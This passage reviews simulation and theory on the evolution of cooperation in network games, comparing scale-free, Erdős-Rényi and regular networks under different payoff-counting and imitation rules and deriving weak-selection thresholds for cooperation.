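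Loops also help to explain the difference. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues cite estimates that the number of loops of length L grows as (⟨k⟩ − 1)^L on Erdős-Rényi networks and as (log N)^L on BA networks of N players. For triangles among 4,000 players with an average degree of 4, these expressions come to 27 and about 570, although they give the counts only up to a constant factor. A BA network therefore has far more loops where a core can start, and its hubs connect loops that would otherwise be separate.

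Poncela and colleagues found that the composition of the core on BA networks also changes with b. Up to about b = 1.7, the core contains players of every degree. Above that value, it shrinks to the best-connected players. All players above a threshold degree, which depends on b, are permanent cooperators, and almost none below it are.

They also varied the starting share of cooperators. On Erdős-Rényi networks, this did not change the proportion of permanent cooperators. On BA networks, it made a moderate difference below b = 1.7 and very little above. The starting share mainly affected how many of the other players became permanent defectors and how many kept switching. At higher b, cooperation survived on Erdős-Rényi networks only if the starting share of cooperators exceeded a minimum. On BA networks, average cooperation rose above zero with even a few initial cooperators. This is some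 evidence against the worry that cooperators succeed on scale-free networks only because they start as half the population. But an average over many runs does not show how often a few cooperators succeed, and the simulations used the payoffs of the weak prisoner's dilemma.

A single core seems to require a very unequal network. Poncela and colleagues simulated 2,000 players on a series of networks ranging from BA to Erdős-Rényi. Cooperation fell smoothly along the series, and a few runs produced more than one core as soon as the network became slightly less unequal than a BA network. The researchers suspect that the boundary lies at a power-law exponent of γ = 3, above which η stays finite however large the network grows. Even BA networks may have a few lasting cooperators outside the main core. In networks of 120,000 players, Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and colleagues (2013), in *Cooperation in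 changing environments*, found up to 14 well-connected players who stayed cooperators throughout although they were cut off from the main core. These players had an extremely small chance of switching.

### Sudden collapse, gradual decline and the way back

On Erdős-Rényi networks, the probability that a network contains at least one cooperator core falls below 1 at an intermediate b and then jumps to zero at b = 2. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues compare this to a first-order transition, in which a quantity jumps from one value to another, as density does when water boils. On BA networks, the probability is still 1 beyond b = 2 and then declines to zero without a jump, as in a second-order, or continuous, transition. Both comparisons are based on the shape of the curves.

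Another test is to raise b, then lower it again and see whether cooperation returns along the same path. If it does not, the system shows hysteresis. *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (2009) treats hysteresis as a characteristic feature of first-order transitions, in which two phases can coexist. In games of imitation, a population in which everyone defects cannot recover at any value of b because there is no cooperator left to copy. A fair test therefore has to keep a few players of each strategy in the population.

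Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran such tests on networks of 120,000 players, changing b in small steps and letting the population settle each time. Random regular networks always followed the same path as b rose and fell. Erdős-Rényi networks did too if the researchers reversed the change in b while both strategies were still common. If they waited until all but about 0.2% of the players had adopted the same strategy, the two paths differed on all 1,000 Erdős-Rényi networks.

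The clusters explain why the level of cooperation depends on whether b is rising or falling. As b rises from 1, one giant core on an Erdős-Rényi network stays intact until about b = 1.16 and then breaks up quickly. At 1.23 there are about 160 cores, and the largest contains 15% of the players. By 1.8 only one very small core remains. When b falls again, this core is too small to gain much from nearby players who switch strategies and happen to be cooperating, and it does not grow noticeably until b is about 1.6. From 1.5 to 1.23, the level of cooperation is almost the same as when b was rising. Below 1.23 it is lower again, because separate cores rejoin more slowly than the giant core broke apart.

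Only about 5% of the BA networks showed strong hysteresis at first. The researchers suspected that the populations had not come close enough to full cooperation or full defection, so they repeated the test with a rule that kept a few players of each strategy alive. All 100 BA networks then showed hysteresis. As b decreased, the core was smaller than it had been at the same b on the way up, starting from about b = 2.5, and b had to fall below 1, outside the prisoner's dilemma, before almost everyone cooperated again. Random regular networks never showed hysteresis, so some inequality in degree seems necessary for it. But because hysteresis occurs on BA networks even though the core disappears gradually, it is a poor guide to the order of the transition in these models.

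The abrupt drop in cooperation that link costs cause on BA networks, described earlier, looks like a first-order transition. In *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on scale-free networks*, Miękisz, Mohamadichamgavi and Łącki (2023) simulated 10,000 players who copied their best-scoring neighbour, apart from rare mistakes. At b = 1.5, cooperation dropped when the cost g reached about 0.46 per link. At that cost, a single population with an average degree of 12 moved back and forth between almost full cooperation and a mixture of strategies, which is typical of a first-order transition in a finite system. They found nothing similar on Erdős-Rényi networks.

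Their estimate of the critical cost depends directly on η. A lone defector among cooperators has ⟨k⟩ neighbours on average and earns ⟨k⟩(b − g). A typical neighbour has η⟨k⟩ neighbours, earns 1 from all but one of them and pays g for each link. The two incomes are equal when

g = [⟨k⟩(η − b) − 1] / [⟨k⟩(η − 1)].

A larger η raises this cost, so more unequal networks should tolerate higher link costs. With η at about 2.3 for 10,000 players, the formula gives a cost of 0.55 for an average degree of 12 and b = 1.5. The simulated value is 0.46, so the formula is only a rough guide.

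### Clusters in a hidden space

Lattice clusters are compact because neighbours are close together in space. A scale-free network has no obvious space, but many real networks behave as if they had one. They contain many triangles. Researchers measure this with the clustering coefficient, the proportion of pairs of a player's neighbours who are also neighbours of each other. Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, studied networks in which the triangles arise from players' positions in a hidden space.

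In Kleineberg's model, each player has a position on a disc. The angle represents similarity, so that players at nearby angles are alike. The distance from the centre represents popularity, with hubs closest to the centre. Two players are neighbours with probability

1 / (1 + e^((x − R)/(2τ))),

where x is the distance between them in hyperbolic geometry, R is the radius of the disc, and τ, the "temperature", controls randomness. At x = R the probability is one half. If τ is small, players closer together than R almost always have a link and those farther apart almost never do. Two neighbours of the same player are then often near each other as well, which produces triangles. A larger τ adds random long-range links and lowers clustering. Hubs have links to players at many different angles, whatever the value of τ.

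Players accumulated payoffs with R = 1 and P = 0, as in the other simulations, but S was negative. Each player picked a random neighbour and copied it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/0.5)), where d is the neighbour's payoff minus the player's own. A player has an 88% chance of copying a neighbour who earns 1 more and a 12% chance of copying one who earns 1 less. Because a player can always copy someone poorer, no cooperator is strictly permanent, and clusters survive only by regaining the cooperators they lose.

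When half the players, chosen at random, started as cooperators at T = 1.2 and S = −0.2, cooperation first declined. The remaining cooperators became concentrated at certain angles, and cooperation spread from there until only the borders of the clusters were still changing. Kleineberg calls a group of players whose angles lie within one interval a metric cluster.

For a harder test, Kleineberg set T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, which is equivalent to a donation game with b/c = 3. The networks had 20,000 players with an average degree of about 6, and half the players always began as cooperators. What differed was which half:

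| Initial cooperators | Result after 200,000 updates |
|---|---|
| random players | very little cooperation on any of the networks |
| one connected group, spread over all angles | very little cooperation |
| mainly hubs | high cooperation on very unequal networks (low γ), helped by strong clustering; otherwise defectors win |
| one metric cluster | cooperation lasts if γ is above about 2.5, the clustering coefficient above about 0.5 and the cluster larger than about 1,000 players |

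The connected group shows that links among cooperators are not enough for them to survive. In a small example in which a quarter of the players cooperated, a connected group had 125 links to defectors, while a metric cluster of the same size had 53, mostly at its border. At S = −0.5, a cooperator loses 0.5 and a defector gains 1.5 from each of these links. Size matters because larger clusters have proportionally less border. When Kleineberg divided the cooperators among several metric clusters, their survival depended on the number of players in each cluster, regardless of the size of the whole network.

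Heterogeneity hinders a metric cluster because it adds links from the cluster's hubs to defectors at distant angles, or from defecting hubs into the cluster. But it also lets cooperating hubs spread cooperation to the rest of the population. The value of γ above which metric clusters do better than hubs depends on the payoffs and on clustering. On artificial networks, hubs did better at γ = 2.4 with a clustering coefficient of 0.5, and metric clusters did better at γ = 2.9 with a coefficient of 0.6.

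Two real networks showed the same contrast. On an Internet network with γ = 2.1 and clustering of 0.22, cooperation survived at some payoffs only if the initial cooperators were hubs. On a coauthorship network of 1,905 scientists, with γ = 3.9 and clustering of 0.66, it survived at some payoffs only if the initial cooperators formed a metric cluster. Half of 1,905 is slightly under 1,000, so the size condition in the table is approximate.

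Kleineberg argues that a clustered start is more realistic than a random one, because Internet nodes in the same country lie close together on the map and countries differ in their attitudes to problems such as climate change. But the harder test shows only that a large cluster present from the start can keep its size. As the networks grew, the share of cooperators levelled off near one half, the same as at the start. Cooperators scattered at random formed no lasting clusters under these payoffs.

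Later work suggests that long-range links harm cooperation more than unequal degrees do. In *Geometric detection of hierarchical backbones in real networks*, Ortiz, García-Pérez and Serrano (2020) took four real networks, removed links between nodes that were less similar than a random model would predict, and simulated the prisoner's dilemma on the filtered networks. In a network of chords in popular music, the filter removed 73% of the links and kept 83% of the nodes. When 80% of the nodes started as cooperators, the final share of cooperators was up to eight times as high as on the full network. Removing the same number of links at random brought no substantial gain. Except under very strict filtering, the relative spread of degrees changed little, so the hubs remained but had fewer links to dissimilar nodes.

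## Does the advantage survive other ways of counting payoffs and copying neighbours?

Cooperating hubs hold cooperator cores together on Barabási-Albert (BA) networks because they earn more than the players around them, which they do because the models add up each player's payoffs. Suppose a cooperating hub has 20 cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour linked only to the hub, and b = 1.5 in the weak prisoner's dilemma. With accumulated payoffs the hub earns 20 and the defector 1.5, so the hub never copies the defector. In each round the defector copies the hub with probability (20 − 1.5)/(21 × 1.5), or about 0.59.

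With average payoffs the hub earns 20/21, or 0.95, and the defector still earns 1.5, so the defector now never copies the hub. The hub compares itself with the defector only once in 21 rounds on average, but when it does, it copies the defector with probability (1.5 − 0.95)/1.5, or about 0.37. As a defector the hub averages 20 × 1.5/21 = 1.43, which is more than any cooperator can average, so any of its 20 cooperating neighbours may copy it.

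Having more neighbours would not make a cooperating hub any safer, because its average payoff cannot exceed 1, while a defector whose neighbours all cooperate averages b.

### From accumulated to average payoffs

Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, moved from one way of counting to the other in small steps. A player with k neighbours and an accumulated payoff of P had the payoff

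αP + (1 − α)P/k,

so that α = 1 gives accumulated payoffs and α = 0 gives averages. They simulated BA networks of 5,000 to 50,000 players with four neighbours on average, starting with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. At α = 1, cooperators dominated for every b between 1 and 2. As α fell, their share declined continuously, and at α = 0 they were almost extinct for any b above 1.2, much as on regular networks. Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci, in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, found a similar steady decline when they divided the accumulated payoff by kᵈ and raised d from 0 to 1.

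At b = 1.5, Szolnoki and colleagues sorted the players into three classes by degree. As α fell, the class with the fewest neighbours stopped cooperating first and the class with the most neighbours stopped last, so the hubs were still cooperating when overall cooperation was only moderate. The example above suggests why. The hub with 20 cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour earns 0.95 + 19.05α, which exceeds the defector's 1.5 once α is above 0.03. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and one such defector earns 0.75 + 2.25α, which exceeds 1.5 only if α is above one third.

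The direction in which strategies spread was just as sensitive to small amounts of accumulated payoff. At α = 1, players with middling or high degrees practically never changed strategy, and others copied them. Strategies generally spread from players with more neighbours to players with fewer at any α above 0. This direction reversed only at α = 0, where players with few neighbours were the only ones to pass their strategies on. Near α = 0, however, the hubs switched back and forth between strategies far more often. Szolnoki and colleagues conclude that cooperation declines because cooperators repeatedly lose the hubs for a while, although they hold them most of the time.

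### Starting from defectors alone

Ichinose and Sayama, in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, asked whether cooperators can reach the hubs. They started with 5,000 defectors on BA networks with reshuffled links. Cooperators appeared only through random mutation, which changed each player's strategy about once every 200 generations. Cooperation in the weak prisoner's dilemma was still much higher with accumulated payoffs than with averaged payoffs.

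As the average degree rose from 4 to 16, cooperation fell under accumulated payoffs and rose under average payoffs, which narrowed the gap between the two. Ichinose and Sayama explain the fall by noting that a new cooperator with more neighbours has to face more defectors. They suggest that cooperation rose under average payoffs because extra links make rare cooperators more likely to meet one another.

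They also recorded who copied whom in the first 500 generations, at b = 1.2 and an average degree of 8. With average payoffs, cooperation spread mostly from players with few neighbours, and only such players could change a hub's strategy. With accumulated payoffs, players of many degrees spread cooperation, but no player changed a hub's strategy.

The result did not carry over well to the donation game. Ichinose and Sayama set c = b − 1 and varied b from 1 to 2. Cooperation dropped sharply under both ways of counting payoffs, and the pattern from the weak prisoner's dilemma appeared only at b = 1.1, where the benefit is 11 times the cost. Accumulated payoffs therefore help rare cooperators much less when cooperators lose payoff to each defecting neighbour.

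### When every game has a price

Hubs can also lose their advantage even when payoffs accumulate. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda (2007) subtracted a fixed amount h from both players' payoffs in every game, whatever they did. This leaves the dilemma intact, since a player still gains b − 1 by defecting against a cooperator. The hub in the first example now earns 20 − 21h and its defecting neighbour earns 1.5 − h, so the hub earns less than the defector once h exceeds 0.925. If only ten of the hub's other 20 neighbours cooperate, this happens once h exceeds 0.425.

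Masuda compared BA networks with random regular networks, both with 5,000 players and an average degree of 8. Half the players began as cooperators. The cost made no difference on the regular networks, and a large difference on the BA networks:

| Cost per game, h | Cooperation on BA networks |
|---|---|
| below 0.24 | higher than on regular networks, as in the earlier studies |
| 0.3 | higher only for b up to 1.4 |
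| 0.6 | higher only for b up to 1.1 |
| 1 | no advantage left |
| 2 or more | stays close to the initial one half for a very long time |

At b = 1.5, players with more neighbours earned more if the cost h was below 0.24 and less if it was higher. Above 0.24, the hubs were therefore the poorest players and copied their neighbours. When h was 2 or more, players with few neighbours lost the least and kept their initial strategies, some for over 300,000 generations. BA networks then seem to do better than regular ones, but Masuda expects this advantage to disappear if the simulation runs long enough. The donation game gave qualitatively similar results.

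Miękisz, Mohamadichamgavi and Łącki studied the same kind of charge, a link cost, but cooperation in their model collapsed only when the cost reached about 0.46. They used a different copying rule and a higher average degree, so the two thresholds are not directly comparable. How much of the population already cooperates probably matters too. A cooperator earns 1 from each game with another cooperator, so a population that already cooperates can withstand a link cost that would leave hubs with low payoffs if only half the population cooperated.

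Cooperators' success also depends on whether they contribute a fixed amount in every game or divide one fixed amount among all their neighbours. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* (Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos, 2009) compared these arrangements on scale-free networks of 1,000 players. Cooperators could dominate under the first, and they did far better under the second.

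### Why a constant matters on unequal networks

Masuda's cost amounts to subtracting the same number from all four payoffs of the game. In a population where everyone meets everyone, this has no effect under proportional imitation, because only payoff differences matter. Researchers have therefore often fixed two of the four payoffs, usually R = 1 and P = 0, and treated the result as general.

Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, showed that this is a mistake when degrees differ and payoffs accumulate. If we add a constant a to every payoff, a player with k neighbours receives an extra ak. The difference between the accumulated payoffs of players j and i then becomes

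Πⱼ − Πᵢ + a(kⱼ − kᵢ).

On a regular network kⱼ = kᵢ, so the extra term disappears. With average payoffs, every player gains a, so the payoff difference stays the same on any network. On an unequal network with accumulated payoffs, a positive constant favours players with more neighbours and a negative one favours players with fewer.

Simulations confirm that shifting the payoffs has a large effect. Luthi and colleagues did this for the snowdrift game on networks of 4,900 players. When they subtracted 1 from every payoff, scale-free networks seemed to have less cooperation than lattices. When they added 1, scale-free networks had no real advantage over random ones. Tomassini and colleagues found that subtracting 1 lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma on BA networks, while adding 5 led to high cooperation in some runs and mass defection in others.

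Adding a constant to every payoff could undermine cooperation because defecting hubs also receive this bonus for every game they play. In the two-hub mechanism, the defecting hub switches to cooperation because its payoff falls once its neighbours have copied it. Suppose a cooperating hub with 20 cooperating outer neighbours is linked to a defecting hub with 30 defecting ones. At b = 1.5, the cooperating hub earns 20 and the defecting hub 1.5. If every payoff rises by 5, the cooperating hub earns 125 from its 21 games and the defecting hub 156.5 from its 31. Now the cooperating hub may copy the defecting one, and the outcome depends on which strategy the largest hubs play first.

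Luthi and colleagues proposed a way of counting payoffs that keeps the hubs' advantage but removes the effect of adding a constant to every payoff. They subtract from each payoff the amount that a player can guarantee itself, then add up the results. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a player can guarantee itself P by defecting. The constant raises P by the same amount as the other payoffs, so it cancels out. Under this scheme, scale-free networks still had more cooperation than networks whose nodes have similar degrees, though usually less than under plain accumulation.

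Subtracting P is equivalent to setting it to 0, as Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts did in their 2006 study. Their results for the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt therefore hold for games in which two defectors gain and lose nothing. They do not extend to games in which two defectors lose something by meeting, or in which every meeting brings some income.

### Is adding up payoffs the natural choice?

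Maciejewski and colleagues defend accumulated payoffs by arguing that averaging changes the game itself. In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, helping lowers the giver's accumulated payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3. With averages, on a star whose hub has 20 outer neighbours, an outer player who helps the hub loses 1, but the hub gains only 3/20, or 0.15. When the hub helps an outer player, it loses only 0.05 and the outer player gains the full 3. Most players in a star or a scale-free network have few neighbours, so averaging makes cooperation less favourable for most of the population.

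This is a good reason not to treat averages as the neutral option. But partners who bring in income usually also take time and effort. Tomassini and colleagues note that someone with many contacts probably sees each of them less often, and that averages roughly account for the effort of keeping up a relationship. They also object that BA networks grow as if links took no effort, so the simulations place players on a ready-made network that favours hubs. Luthi and colleagues note, however, that some people do manage to keep many more contacts than others, perhaps through better social skills or more opportunities.

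When players have limited time, the result falls between the two extremes. If each player starts one game per round with a random neighbour, and the degrees of neighbours are uncorrelated, a player with k neighbours takes part in about 1 + k/⟨k⟩ games. At an average degree of 4, a hub with 40 neighbours plays about 11 games and a player with two neighbours about 1.5. The hub plays about seven times as many games, compared with 20 times as many if everyone plays with every neighbour.

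Maciejewski and colleagues simulated a model of this kind, in which games and strategy updates happen at random moments and a player's payoff returns to zero whenever it copies a neighbour. Scale-free networks supported more cooperation than lattices when updates were frequent, and did best with about three updates per game. When games were much more frequent than updates, the two kinds of network became almost indistinguishable. Some players on the lattice happened to play more games than others, earned more and so rarely copied anyone, which let them accumulate still more and in effect become hubs without having extra neighbours.

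Whether accumulating payoffs is realistic depends on whether an additional partner leaves a player better off after costs. In simulations by Szolnoki and colleagues, a very small gain per partner was enough to keep cooperators on the hubs most of the time, but not to keep cooperation high. In Masuda's simulations, a small loss per partner was enough to turn the hubs into followers that copied their neighbours.

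### Other ways of copying neighbours

Proportional imitation protects hubs in a second way, because its constant U₀ grows with the larger of the two players' degrees. Luthi and colleagues noticed that this makes a hub slow to switch even when its payoff is low. Suppose b = 1.5 and a cooperating hub has 100 defecting neighbours, each with three cooperating neighbours. The hub earns nothing and its neighbours earn 4.5, but the probability that it copies the one it compares itself with is only 4.5/150, or 3%. A cooperator with only three such neighbours would switch with certainty. Luthi and colleagues replaced U₀ with the largest possible payoff difference between the two players, here 4.5, so that the hub also switches with certainty. Unequal degrees still helped cooperation after this change.

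Wu, Xu and Wang tested other rules in *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* (2005). They scored players by average payoff on BA networks of 10,000 players with an average degree of 4. When players copied their best-scoring neighbour, cooperators survived at every b but were few over a wide range of b. Under proportional imitation, cooperators almost vanished above b = 1.4. A third rule let players occasionally copy a lower-scoring neighbour. Cooperators then died out above a threshold value of b, which was lower when such mistakes were more common. Random regular networks gave broadly similar results under each rule, so Wu, Xu and Wang concluded that the scale-free structure might not be the crucial factor.

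Their test changed both how payoffs were counted and how players copied neighbours. When they went back to accumulated payoffs under proportional imitation, cooperation was again high at all values of b, so averaging explains much of the loss. To isolate the copying rule, Tomassini and colleagues kept accumulated payoffs and had players copy their best-scoring neighbour. Cooperation on BA networks stayed higher than on regular and random networks, but it fell at high b and varied widely between runs. At b = 1.8, cooperation never recovered from its initial drop in about a fifth of the runs. If the largest hub defects among cooperators and everyone updates at once, all its neighbours defect in the next round. When players updated one at a time, cooperation was higher and varied much less.

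Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared seven rules in a single model. Their artificial networks had 1,000 players with ten neighbours on average. Each player had its own probability of cooperating, which it could change every ten rounds under most of the rules. With T = 1.5, they obtained the following results:

| Rule | Uses neighbours' payoffs? | Result |
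|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation, or a similar rule with rare mistakes | yes | at S = 0, cooperation above one half on scale-free networks and lower elsewhere; at S = −0.5, mostly defection, with a little cooperation around hubs |
| Death-birth updating, or copying the best-scoring neighbour | yes | some cooperation on every fixed network, at levels that depend on the network |
| Copying a random neighbour | no | average cooperation stays at its initial level on every network |
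| Moving towards the best reply to the neighbours' last actions | no | cooperation disappears on every network |
| Learning only from one's own past payoffs | no | the network makes no difference |

The advantage of hubs thus depends on players seeing and acting on what their neighbours earn. Even under rules that use payoffs, scale-free networks do not always have the most cooperation. *Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks* (2014) describes a rule based on local optimisation, with payoffs that carry over from earlier rounds. Under this rule, random and small-world networks had more cooperation than BA networks in suitable conditions.

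Cardillo, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2010) tested which copying rule would itself spread in *Coevolution of strategies and update rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma game*. Each player had both a strategy and a copying rule, and a player who copied a neighbour took over both. The networks had 5,000 players, and payoffs accumulated. On BA, Erdős-Rényi and intermediate networks, proportional imitation completely replaced a rule much like death-birth updating, at every b and from any initial share above zero. Cooperation then depended on the network just as it does when everyone uses proportional imitation, and was highest on the BA networks.

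This gives some support to the standard rule, proportional imitation, but the contest may favour it simply because its users have far fewer chances to abandon it. A player using proportional imitation keeps its rule unless it meets someone with a higher payoff, whereas a player using the rival rule copies somebody in every round. The contest also included only rules based on comparing payoffs.

### Conformity

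People also copy what is common around them. *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks* (Peña, Volken and colleagues, 2009) models this by letting players sometimes ignore payoffs. A player picks a neighbour and, with probability α, can copy it only if most of the player's neighbours use that neighbour's strategy. The probability of copying is then the difference between the numbers of neighbours using the two strategies, divided by the player's degree. With probability 1 − α, the player instead uses proportional imitation with accumulated payoffs.

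A cooperating hub with 20 neighbours, 12 of whom defect and earn 1.5 each, earns 8, so it would never copy a defector under proportional imitation. A conforming hub picks a defector with probability 12/20 and copies it with probability (12 − 8)/20, a 12% chance overall. If α = 0.1, the hub therefore has a 1.2% chance of switching each round, whatever it earns. The risk is greater early in a simulation, because cooperation usually falls before cooperating hubs can rebuild it, leaving most of a hub's neighbours defecting. Peña and colleagues followed the largest hub in one run with α = 0.1 and b = 1.35. It began as a cooperator, copied a defector after about 100 rounds, and soon had no cooperating neighbours.

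On rings, where all players have the same degree, conformity raised cooperation by helping clusters form. On BA networks with an average degree of 8 and α of 0.2 or more, cooperation fell to about the level found on rings. Conformity helped at every value of b only when the average degree was 4 and α was below 0.3. With an average degree of 8, conformity also drove the population to either full cooperation or full defection, and starting with 55% cooperators instead of 45% could drastically change the outcome.

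Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026), in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, found the same contrast in a game played in groups. Each player belongs to one group centred on itself and one centred on each neighbour. A cooperator pays 1 into the pool of each of its groups, and each pool is multiplied by r and shared equally among the group's members. A player deciding whether to copy a neighbour considers both the difference in their payoffs and the share of its own neighbourhood, itself included, that uses the neighbour's strategy. Players differ in how much weight they give to each factor. The networks had 1,000 players with four neighbours on average.

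Conformity raised cooperation on a ring when r was 3 or more, but made little difference to average cooperation on a small-world network. On BA networks without conformity, cooperators took over completely when r was 4 or 5. When the players' weights ranged evenly from pure payoff to pure conformity, cooperation was much lower than without conformity at r = 3 and matched it only at r = 5. When most players were strong conformists, about half the runs with r of 3 or more ended in full cooperation and the rest in full defection. Strong conformity also produced some cooperation at r of 2 or less, where there had been none, because payoffs hardly affected the outcome any more.

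Manfredi and colleagues, like Peña and colleagues, attribute the harm on BA networks to hubs that follow the majority of their neighbours. Manfredi and colleagues cite two models by Szolnoki and Perc in which the harm can be avoided. In one, payoffs are divided by degree, and in the other, players with more neighbours are less inclined to conform.

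## Why does degree heterogeneity raise the threshold for cooperation under weak selection?

In the simulations described so far, neighbours copy a cooperating hub because of its high income. Under weak selection, income has almost no influence on who copies whom, so hubs lose most of this advantage.

### Fixation probability

Without mutation, a finite population always ends up with a single strategy, because players can copy only strategies that somebody still uses. Let ρ_C be the fixation probability of a single cooperator among defectors, and ρ_D that of a single defector among cooperators.

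If payoffs have no effect, a new strategy's chance of taking over depends only on where it starts. Under death-birth updating, a strategy that starts with a player of degree k takes over with probability k/(N⟨k⟩), that player's share of all link ends. In the star of 100 players, this probability is 1/2 for the hub and 1/198 for each outer player. The average over all players is 1/N on any network. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) showed in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* that the two usual tests of whether selection favours cooperation, ρ_C > 1/N and ρ_C > ρ_D, agree for the donation game with average payoffs and death-birth updating. Whenever weak selection raises ρ_C above 1/N, it lowers ρ_D below 1/N.

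### Rivals two steps apart

Ohtsuki and colleagues found in 2006 that on large regular networks, selection favours cooperation under death-birth updating if b/c > k. If each player has four neighbours, the benefit of helping must be more than four times its cost to the helper.

The rule follows from which players compete with each other. When a player gives up its strategy, its neighbours compete to supply the new one. These rivals are two steps apart, connected through that player. If one rival cooperates and another defects, both receive the same from the player between them, so any difference in what they receive must come from their other k − 1 neighbours. Konno (2010), in *A Condition for Cooperation in a Game on Complex Networks*, calculates that, on average, the cooperating rival has exactly one more cooperator among these neighbours than the defecting rival has. The extra cooperator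 adds b to the cooperating rival's payoff, but cooperating with all k neighbours subtracts ck, so the cooperating rival does better only if b > ck.

A rough explanation for the difference of one is that each of a player's k neighbours last copied one of its own k neighbours, so on average one of them copied this player.

Under pairwise comparison, a player compares itself with one random neighbour and either copies it or keeps its own strategy, so a cooperator competes with the same players it helps. McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2019), in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, proved that weak selection never favours cooperation on regular networks under this rule. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, reached the same conclusion for birth-death updating, however the cooperators are arranged at the start.

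### Tracing strategies back to a common ancestor

On a regular network, every player has the same number of rivals and helpers. When degrees differ, a single degree k no longer describes the competition. Allen and colleagues found an exact threshold for any network under weak selection. For stronger selection, no efficient general method exists unless P = NP, and most computer scientists doubt that P = NP.

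Their method starts from random copying. A player's present strategy came from a random neighbour, which took it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. Traced backwards, the strategy's history is a random walk on the network. If the walks of two players meet, the players have a common ancestor and therefore the same strategy. The coalescence time τᵢⱼ is the expected number of steps before the walks from players i and j meet, when one of the two walkers, chosen at random, moves at each step. It is 0 if i and j are the same player, and otherwise

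τᵢⱼ = 1 + ½ Σₘ (pᵢₘ τₘⱼ + pⱼₘ τᵢₘ),

where pᵢₘ is the probability of stepping from i to m. This is 1 divided by i's degree if m is a neighbour and 0 if it is not. Allen and colleagues proved that τᵢⱼ is also the expected number of rounds in which i and j use different strategies before one strategy takes over.

Now start at a player chosen in proportion to its degree, take n random steps, and note the coalescence time between the first and last players. The average over all such walks is tₙ. If T is the expected number of rounds until one strategy takes over, selection favours cooperation when

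−c(T − t₀) + b(T − t₁) > −c(T − t₂) + b(T − t₃).

The left side is a cooperator's payoff over that time. It pays c in all T rounds, since t₀ = 0, and its neighbour cooperates in T − t₁ of them. The right side is the payoff of a rival two steps away, whose own neighbours are three steps from the cooperator. T cancels, which leaves −ct₂ + b(t₃ − t₁) > 0. If t₃ is larger than t₁, the critical ratio is therefore

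(b/c)* = t₂ / (t₃ − t₁).

For four players in a row, solving the equations gives a coalescence time of 15/7 for each end player and its neighbour, 23/7 for the two middle players, 32/7 for players two steps apart and 39/7 for the two end players. Averaging over walks gives t₁ = 53/21, t₂ = 32/21 and t₃ = 61/21. The smallest is t₂ because a two-step walk often returns to its starting point, where the coalescence time is 0. The critical ratio is 32/(61 − 53) = 4.

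Allen and colleagues checked the theory with simulations on several kinds of unequal network, including a BA network of 100 players. The predicted threshold remained accurate when cooperating reduced a player's fitness by 2.5%, the reduction measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast.

The critical b/c ratio does not determine how strongly selection acts once b/c exceeds it. The change in ρ_C is proportional to −ct₂ + b(t₃ − t₁), so two networks with the same critical ratio can still have very different fixation probabilities. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) compares two unequal networks of 50 players and cautions that the critical ratio does not fully describe the effect of selection.

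### How η enters the threshold

The exact method requires one equation for every pair of players. That is 4,950 equations for 100 players and about 50 million for 10,000. It also does not show directly what unequal degrees do. Wang and colleagues therefore derived an approximation by ignoring the correlations between neighbours' strategies as they change. Let πᵤ be player u's share of all link ends, and let Rₙ be the probability that a random walk is back at its starting point after n steps. In this notation their condition is

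b(R₁ + R₂ − 2Σπᵤ²) > c(R₀ + R₁ − 2Σπᵤ²).

A walk of zero steps ends where it starts, so R₀ = 1. A single step always leads to another player, so R₁ = 0. Since πᵤ = kᵤ/(N⟨k⟩), the sum Σπᵤ² equals ⟨k²⟩/(N⟨k⟩²), or η/N.

To find R₂ when all links have equal weight, note that the first step is equally likely to follow any link in either direction. Each of these directed steps has probability 1/(N⟨k⟩). A step that arrives at a player with k neighbours goes straight back with probability 1/k, and k different steps arrive there. Each player thus contributes k × 1/k = 1, and the total is N/(N⟨k⟩), or 1/⟨k⟩. Unequal degrees do not change this value. Putting the terms together gives b(1/⟨k⟩ − 2η/N) > c(1 − 2η/N), or

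(b/c)* = (N − 2η) / (N/⟨k⟩ − 2η),

as long as the denominator is positive.

Unequal degrees raise the threshold because they reduce the benefit term by a larger proportion than the cost term. With N = 100, ⟨k⟩ = 4 and η = 2.07, the amount subtracted from both sides, 2η/N, is about 0.04. That is 4% of the 1 on the cost side and 17% of the 0.25 on the benefit side. The threshold rises from 4.26 at η = 1 to 4.60 at η = 2.07. The increase is modest on a sparse network and much larger on a dense one:

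| Average degree (N = 100) | η = 1 | η = 2.07 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.26 | 4.60 | 4.95 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 23.5 |
| 20 | 32.7 | about 111 | −94 |

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by η gives the formula for a regular network, (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), with N replaced by N/η and k by ⟨k⟩. A network of 100 players with η = 2.07 thus behaves like a regular network of about 48 players. Lines of descent pass through hubs more often than through other players, so two lines meet sooner than they would on a regular network. A cooperator's rivals are then more likely to have inherited their surroundings from the same recent ancestor, so they have nearly as many cooperating neighbours as the cooperator does.

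The effect depends on η relative to N, so it fades in large sparse populations. With 10,000 players and an average degree of 4, the threshold is about 4.002 at η = 1 and 4.005 at η = 2.07.

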